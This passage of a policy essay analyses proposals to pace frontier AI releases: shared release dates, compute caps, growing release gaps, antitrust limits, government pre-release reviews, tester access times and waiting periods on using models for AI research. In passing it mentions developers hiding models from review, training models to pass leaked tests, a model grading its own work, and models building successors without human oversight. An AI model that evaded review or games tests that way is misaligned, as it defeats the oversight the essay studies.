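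The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its other conclusions look wrong on its own numbers. Qi says that without an agreement both firms release at 0.38, and cites as confirmation the frontier models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released between 12 and 24 November 2025. But two firms that released together at 0.38 would earn only about 0.15 each, and either would do better to wait until 2.40 and come second. Qi also argues that a compulsory wait after a developer declares its model finished will backfire, because developers must stop improving the model once they declare and so will declare sooner. But in the paper's formula the wait reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so it gives developers no reason to declare sooner.

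The argument for a joint date holds despite these problems, but it also assumes that waiting makes a release safer. In Qi's model, "quality" covers both usefulness and safety, so a firm that waits always releases something less harmful. People who favour scheduled pauses often fear instead that the next AI model will be more dangerous because it is more capable.

### Crowded dates and a smoother cap

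With one shared date, the regulator would receive most of a year's frontier models by the end of June, and the public would get them all on New Year's Eve. Companies that defend computer networks would have to deal with several new models in the same holiday week. The regulator's staff would also work to a single deadline, which can affect how carefully they review. Releases can apparently bunch even without a schedule, as in November 2025, but a shared date would guarantee it.

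One commenter on the essay asked why the cap had to jump once a year when the regulator could raise it slightly every week or month. The commenter thought a fixed period for training and testing each model would stop developers from rushing, even if they didn't all start together.

The author replied that he had not considered this and saw arguments on both sides. Smaller steps would make safety tests more reliable, because each new model would be closer to the ones researchers had used to build the tests. But developers would rush training to launch before their models became outdated, and the regulator would lose the chance to compare models side by side.

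The worry that developers would hurry applies only if finishing early lets them launch early. If a model started under the March cap can't go on sale until the following March, training it faster doesn't help. Losing the side-by-side comparison is a more serious drawback, although the regulator could keep recent models for reference. A smoother cap would also spread out the regulator's work and the releases, so it looks better than the author's reply suggested. Its main disadvantage may be that the public would find dozens of small steps harder to follow than one date.

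### What a cap on training size misses

Either version of the cap limits the size of a training run, but developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer (inference scaling). They can also train it further after pretraining (post-training), often at far lower cost. In January 2025 NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, said it had matched an early OpenAI reasoning model on several tests after spending less than $450 to further train an existing open model.

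The plan lists both as unsolved problems and leaves open whether the regulator should approve how a developer runs a model as well as the model itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in 2025 that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete" and recommended making thresholds easy to update. It still preferred thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to ones based on the developer.

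The exemption for older sizes makes the problem worse. Suppose the cap triples every year and the regulator exempts sizes two generations back. Developers could then train models at a ninth of the current cap without oversight. If someone found a method that needed only a tenth as much computing power, they could build a model as capable as an approved frontier model within the exempt range. Another commenter worried that a developer close to such an advance would pursue it and use the resulting model internally, without ever submitting it.

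The author defended the size cap by arguing that regulators can probably measure computing power but may not recognise an important new algorithm. This is a reasonable argument for starting with size, though it gets weaker as developers rely more on methods that size doesn't capture.

### Gaps that grow after each release

Rolling thresholds need a regulator with the power to block sales. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a June 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed a scheme that developers could start on their own. Each developer would leave a minimum gap between its own frontier releases. The gap would grow by a small amount after each release, for example two weeks, until it reached an agreed maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks.

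A frontier release would be the first public deployment of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power, so patches and minor updates would not count. Developers would use the extra time for deeper safety evaluations, testing by outsiders and summaries of each model's risks.

Consider one developer that now releases a frontier model every six weeks. With a ceiling of 24 weeks, its next seven releases would look like this:

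| Release | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks since the last one | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Week of release | 8 | 18 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 78 | 98 |

The eighth release would come in week 120, so the developer would make 7 releases in the first 104 weeks, compared with 17 at a constant gap of six weeks. With gaps capped at 12 weeks, it would make 9. The proposal's main attraction is that the early steps are small, with each wait at most two weeks longer than the one before.

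Counting releases overstates the slowdown, however. If a developer's internal models improve steadily, its newest public model lags behind them by an average of half the gap between releases, or 3 weeks with a 6-week gap and 10 weeks with a 20-week gap. After two years, the public would be about 7 weeks further behind the laboratory than it is now, while the laboratory might be progressing as fast as ever. Each release would also be a bigger jump, and so harder to test with methods designed for the previous model.

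The gaps apply to each developer separately, so four developers with 20-week gaps could together still release a new frontier model every five weeks if their releases were evenly spaced. The proposal limits how often developers can race, but a developer whose gap has just ended still gains by releasing before a rival.

The post compares the scheme to nuclear arms control, where rivals have accepted gradual limits more readily than sudden stops. New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to come down to its limits. But that treaty limited the weapons each side had, and inspectors could check them, whereas a release gap doesn't limit what a developer builds or uses internally.

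If one participant breaks the agreement, the others can shorten their gaps again. This makes joining less risky, but it also means that one breach could bring several delayed models onto the market at once.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

A developer can lengthen the gaps between its own releases, but an agreement among competing developers to do so may be illegal.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal outright, including those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing their effects on competition. An agreement between developers to hold back finished models looks a lot like a limit on output, because customers keep paying for an older product while the developers no longer fear being overtaken.

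An agreement between developers to coordinate release dates may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and exceptions are up to Congress. AI developers who said that competition makes them careless would be making a very similar argument.

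European Union law forbids agreements that limit "technical development", unless they meet strict conditions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Even if Congress exempted a joint AI slowdown from US antitrust law, the companies could still face a case in Europe.

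In September 2026, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown could violate US antitrust law, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (2026). *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, explains that the legality of an agreement depends more on its market effects than on the motives behind it, and that only legislators can create an exemption or a safe harbour. Federal agencies can say they don't intend to sue, but that doesn't stop customers from suing.

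NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The two positions are compatible. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Comparing testing methods usually carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on when to sell.

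Amodei's September essay sought an antitrust waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told reporters that he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they sounded like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse.

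These critics have a point, because large developers would benefit from an agreement that let them all release less often. But in Qi's model, each additional competitor makes firms release earlier, so a policy that increases competition also makes releases less safe. The critics and Qi may both be right. An exemption would answer some of Ferguson's objection if it were open to newcomers on equal terms, covered release dates but not prices, and expired unless Congress renewed it.

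The narrower bill that Congress was considering would not allow a joint pause. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. NDTV Profit reports that legislators had added the bill to an annual defence bill. Under the bill as NDTV Profit describes it, OpenAI could warn Anthropic about a dangerous behaviour, but the two companies could not agree to wait 12 weeks because of it.

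A law could also set the dates or gaps itself, so developers would not need an agreement or an exemption. Rolling thresholds takes this approach. Amodei does too in his November essay, where he asks Congress for legal limits on the pace of the most powerful models. OpenAI's proposal of the same day calls for common rules across the industry but doesn't explain what role the government would play, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If the companies wrote and policed those rules themselves, they would face the problem that OpenAI had raised with Congress in September.

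A court may soon have to consider part of this. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The users claim that the four companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that this made their subscriptions worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That concession is sensible because US courts generally protect joint lobbying, even when the lobbyists want less competition.

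The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several chief executives praising the same essay may not be enough, because the law allows rivals to reach similar views separately. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That ruling does not settle whether a joint slowdown is legal, but the suit shows that developers take a legal risk if they coordinate openly before Congress acts. Successful plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

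### Developers who stay outside

If Congress solved the legal problem and the leading US companies all joined, the gap they could sustain between releases would depend on how far behind them the nearest developer outside the agreement was.

The LessWrong post assumes that leading Chinese developers are three to six months behind the US frontier. Suppose the members all release together every 20 weeks, and a Chinese developer that hasn't joined stays 13 weeks behind them. The outsider catches up with the members' newest public model 13 weeks after each release, then has the best model on the market for the remaining seven weeks. If it is 26 weeks behind, it never gets ahead. So the members can keep the public lead only if the gap between their releases is shorter than their technical lead.

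By the same reasoning, rolling thresholds would be hard to maintain if a capable developer stayed outside the scheme. Models submitted by 30 June would be at least six months old when they went on sale on 31 December, and no larger ones would follow for a year. An outside developer that started six months behind would catch up by release day and then lead until the next one.

This arithmetic probably overstates the danger, because trailing developers often learn from the leaders' public models. If the leaders release less often, those developers have less to copy. The rolling thresholds proposal relies on this, arguing that most companies outside the United States are content to follow the front-runners. It would also use US control over advanced chips as leverage against countries that refuse to cooperate. Both arguments looked stronger before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek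 released a model that, as Qi notes, matched OpenAI's o1 on key tests at a fraction of the cost.

The LessWrong post argues that Chinese developers might want to join. They are already months behind, so a few more weeks would make little difference to them, and US developers would be easier to catch if they slowed down. But the more Chinese developers expected to catch up, the less reason US companies and the US government would have to sign. The offer is most likely to work if both sides fear an accident more than they fear losing ground.

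Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, are harder to bring into the agreement. A regulator can stop a company from selling access to a model before an agreed date, but it can do much less once people have downloaded the model. In Qi's model, a developer that is behind may publish its parameters because this reduces the leader's advantage, and the leader responds by releasing sooner. An open-weight developer outside the agreement could therefore make members hurry even before it had released anything.

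Some of the companies likely to stay outside an agreement are American. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in July 2026 that presented openness as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for their talk of doom.

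OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if open ones face more scrutiny. A shared release schedule has to cover open-weight developers to work for long, but leading companies that ask for this look as if they are trying to restrain their cheapest competitors.

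## Government review periods before a release

A government can delay releases by examining each model before customers get it. This requires no agreement between rivals, so it carries little antitrust risk. The United States has had a mild form of this arrangement since June 2026, and two members of Congress have proposed a stronger one.

### How a review clock works

The review period could start when training ends or when the developer hands over a model it considers ready to sell. Starting when training ends gives the reviewer more time, but the model will still change. If the review starts at the handover, the reviewer sees the actual product, but the developer already has a launch date and customers waiting.

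A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that companies had done a lot of "hand holding" in earlier government tests, explaining what they expected a model to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

The most important design choice is what happens if the review period ends before the reviewer has finished. Under "release unless stopped", the developer may release the model, while under "hold until cleared" it must wait for the reviewer's approval.

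Suppose a developer hands over a model on 2 May and plans to release it on 1 June, but the reviewers are busy with a rival's model and have barely started by then. Under the first rule, the public gets a model that nobody in government has properly tested. Under the second, the developer loses sales through no fault of its own, and a government that is understaffed or dislikes the company can keep the model off the market by doing nothing.

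In June 2026 the two leading US developers proposed different rules for government review before a release. OpenAI's plan, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the requirement therefore binds only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail evaluation.

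The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to Associated Press reporting in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Under a "release unless stopped" rule, Congress could weaken the review just by not raising the centre's budget.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, combines the two approaches. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release,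 but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline. A substantial modification would require a new review, so a developer couldn't submit a weak version and then upgrade it without another review.

| Scheme | Time allowed | Can the reviewer stop a release? | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No | Developer may release |
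| OpenAI's plan | A fixed deadline | No | Developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, possibly 30 more | Generally, until the developer follows its recommendations | Developer may release |
| US drug approval | Target of 6 or 10 months | Yes | Drug stays off the market |

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the executive order in the first row had a longer review period. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The draft would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

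Trump called off the signing while executives were already travelling to Washington for it, Fortune reported. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. According to Gizmodo, his adviser David Sacks had raised the industry's concerns with him the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow innovation, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

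Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day government review period, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order that Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR called this a minor win for the tech industry and considered the rest of the order substantially unchanged.

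Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for "up to" 30 days before its planned release. This is weaker than a 30-day review, because a company that hands over its model three days before release still complies. The developer also chooses the planned release date, and the order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming late in the review.

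The public could wait longer than 30 days for a model, because trusted partners get it first. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the review period comes before the release to those partners. If they then had the model to themselves for two months, the public would wait about three months.

The order covers any model that the director of the NSA designates a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The designation depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify. The order leaves agencies to set the threshold and does not define "trusted partners".

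The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the voluntary system could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

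Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings or spoke to attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

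Developers may submit a model that is as close to launch-ready as possible for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models.

The reported access restrictions during the 30-day review could matter more than its length. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have only limited access. If the report is right, the August framework would restrict internal deployment as well as sales, which few release rules do. But it would also give developers a reason to shorten the review, or to submit a model only after they had finished using it for research.

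On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies supplemented the review with a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and oversight by board committees. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord but objects that it does not specify when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines apply to the companies' procedures and do not delay the release of any particular model.

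The testing centre has a new name that includes "Superintelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". América TeVé reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the President might bring it more money. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems.

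### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

The government intervened in releases before it finished the framework. The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped the model could be released more generally a couple of weeks later.

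This was much closer to "hold until cleared" than anything in the executive order. Lawfare notes that the order's drafters expected complaints that they were creating a de facto licensing scheme, and wrote a disclaimer into it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to agree, and Altman described the preview as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. But a company that wants government contracts and has just watched a rival clash with the administration isn't entirely free to refuse a request.

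That rival was Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The model, Claude Fable 5, was already on sale. The order gives no agency the power to withdraw a model, so the administration must have relied on some other authority or on pressure. Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.2 in November.

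The two episodes weaken the industry's argument that voluntary review is the least burdensome option. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the government had no deadline to stop vetting OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's customers lost a product they had already begun to use. A mandatory 30-day review with published criteria would formally restrict developers more, but it could be easier to plan around. The episodes also give some support to Sacks's fear, since the government was exerting control within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed it.

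### How long outside testers have had

Thirty days is short for a government programme but long by the standards of AI testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures below are better evidence of the general pattern than of any single case. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, SecureBio works on biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

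| Model | Tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
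| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers disclose no figure, so these cases may not be typical. Testers can also receive a different version from the one the public gets.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The US maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 business days if there are no public holidays, so it barely meets that standard. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have contained ten business days.

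A short review period can leave testers with nothing to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Under a "release unless stopped" rule, a reviewer in that position would have no objection on record when the period ended, and the developer could present the model as reviewed.

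### What deadlines did to drug approval

Drug approval offers the best evidence on how fixed deadlines affect reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They first used a statistical model of approval times to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug at each stage of its review. After the deadlines came in, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times:

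- The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).
- The odds that it later received a black-box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).
- The odds that its maker later discontinued at least one form of it were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5).

The intervals are wide because few drugs ran into such problems, so reclassifying a handful could change the result. FDA staff raised a similar objection in a letter to the journal, arguing that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the link to safety problems. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and stood by their conclusion. In a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among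 drugs approved just before a deadline.

Those drugs may have been riskier to begin with, since difficult applications take longer. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, whose applications should have been the most difficult. The harm to safety is plausible but less certain than the bunching, which is well established.

A 30-day AI review would put more pressure on reviewers to finish than the FDA's deadlines did. When an FDA reviewer missed a target date, the drug still stayed off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, a late reviewer would lose the power to hold the model back. The added pressure could lead to hasty objections as well as hasty approvals.

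The FDA also mostly reviews trials that the company has already completed. An AI reviewer with 30 days has to run many of its own tests and still leave the developer enough time to fix the problems they reveal. If testing took 20 days and writing up the results took five, the developer would have five days left for repairs.

The drug evidence suggests that a deadline should come with enough staff to meet it, as the FDA's fees were meant to provide, and that the reviewer should be able to extend it by giving a reason. It doesn't show that deadlines are a mistake. Without a deadline, a reviewer has little reason to hurry, and patients who need a drug suffer from the delay. If a government published the start and end dates of each review, outsiders could also check whether decisions were bunching at day 30.

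### Letting defenders go first

Even a perfect review is not enough if a model is dangerous because it can find flaws in other people's software, since the companies that maintain the software need time to repair it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public.

The online essay *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* calls for the major laboratories and the government to agree on a standard group of organisations that would get each new model first, for two or three months. The group would use the model to improve security, and each member would publish regular reports on whether it considered the model safe. At first the reports would be purely advisory. Over time they would show which organisations judged models well, and governments could later require approval from, for example, a supermajority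 of the group before a release.

Under this proposal, the length of the wait would depend partly on a schedule and partly on evidence. If the next model produced no spike in newly discovered bugs, it could be released quickly. If companies took twice as long to secure their systems, that would be a warning about the model after it.

A commenter objected that early access would concentrate power, because the "trusted" organisations would in practice be those that powerful institutions already vouch for, and even a few months is a significant part of the time before the next model arrives. The commenter also thought skilled attackers would work harder to pass the vetting than busy defenders would. The author replied that laboratories can monitor a few dozen organisations far more easily than the whole public, and that the membership could rotate.

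The reply about monitoring is convincing for misuse, but less so for commercial advantage. A bank that spends three months learning to use a better model while securing its systems gains an advantage, even if it follows every rule. Rotation would help only if there were enough qualified organisations to rotate among. The executive order has the same weakness, since the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together and the public doesn't know the criteria.

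A government review also adds to the delay when it comes before a period reserved for defenders. A 30-day review followed by 90 days for defenders would delay public release by about 17 weeks. A rival outside the scheme that was 13 weeks behind would catch up about a month before the release. Defenders would still have had their head start, but from then on, holding the model back would do much less to keep its capabilities from attackers.

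### The complaint of smaller developers

According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Unlike its largest competitors, a startup cannot tell whether its next model would qualify.

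Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether their exclusion from review helps them. They face fewer obstacles while they catch up with the leaders. But customers may prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Even a published rule would burden small companies more than large ones. Khan compares mandatory evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. A large company can rely on revenue from its other products during a 30-day wait, but a startup may have only one product.

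The case for review is still strong. Governments have access to classified intelligence and employ specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, and no developer can match these resources. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the state. It would also make little sense to exempt every small developer, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

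Much of the complaint concerns secrecy, which the government could reduce with little downside. It could disclose who must submit a model, how long the review lasts and who makes the decision, while keeping the test questions hidden so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. The administration could make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It could not do the same with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so only a review before release could keep such a model out of circulation.

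## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

A developer that holds back a model for a government review or a shared release date can usually keep using it internally. A waiting period bars the developer from using the model to build more capable ones until a set time after its training ends.

### How one model speeds up the next

Much of the work of building an AI model is programming. Researchers write code to filter training data and to make chips calculate more efficiently, run small experiments to compare training methods, and analyse the results. A finished model can do part of this work. If it does so faster than the previous model could, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up work on the one after that.

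Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could "lead" about 26 percent of its research and development work, up from almost none in February. Leading means completing a complex task from start to finish after a simple instruction, under human supervision, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Anthropic had a version of Claude grade the work before people checked the results, so the figure may be too high. The company also said about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering, none of them fully autonomously.

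*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. He presents a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two ends.

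### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal surveys, test scores for released and unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

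Its main conclusion, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The clearest published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

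METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that it made few fully autonomous contributions.

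Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

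Lorica notes that the overall estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest figures look better. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more of the research speeds it up further. Outsiders can't settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

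The evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is stronger than the evidence for how much. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want to look fast. But METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi.

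METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

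### Fourteen days, ninety days or nine months

Anthropic announced its waiting period 25 days after METR's report. The waiting period bars a new frontier model from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait. One of his five principles for legislation is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could then increase substantially.

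The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had already suggested an even longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. The paper proposes that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The group says it is unsure which of its proposals is best and has studied this one less than some of the others.

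| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | Perhaps nine months |
| Start of the clock | End of training | Apparently the end of training | End of training |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | All models |
| Forbidden use | Research aimed at making later models more capable | Making later frontier models more capable | Conducting or assisting AI research |
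| Exemptions | Safety and security work | By implication, work that does not make models more capable | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Who may extend it | Anthropic | A qualified agency | The government, guided by tests of capability |

The nine-month rule covers every model, so nobody has to decide whether a particular one advances the frontier. Developers now use a model internally before they release it, but under this rule the public would often get a model months before the developer's researchers could use it to help build its successors. The AI Futures Project thinks this would give society more time to respond. A 14-day wait is too short to have that effect.

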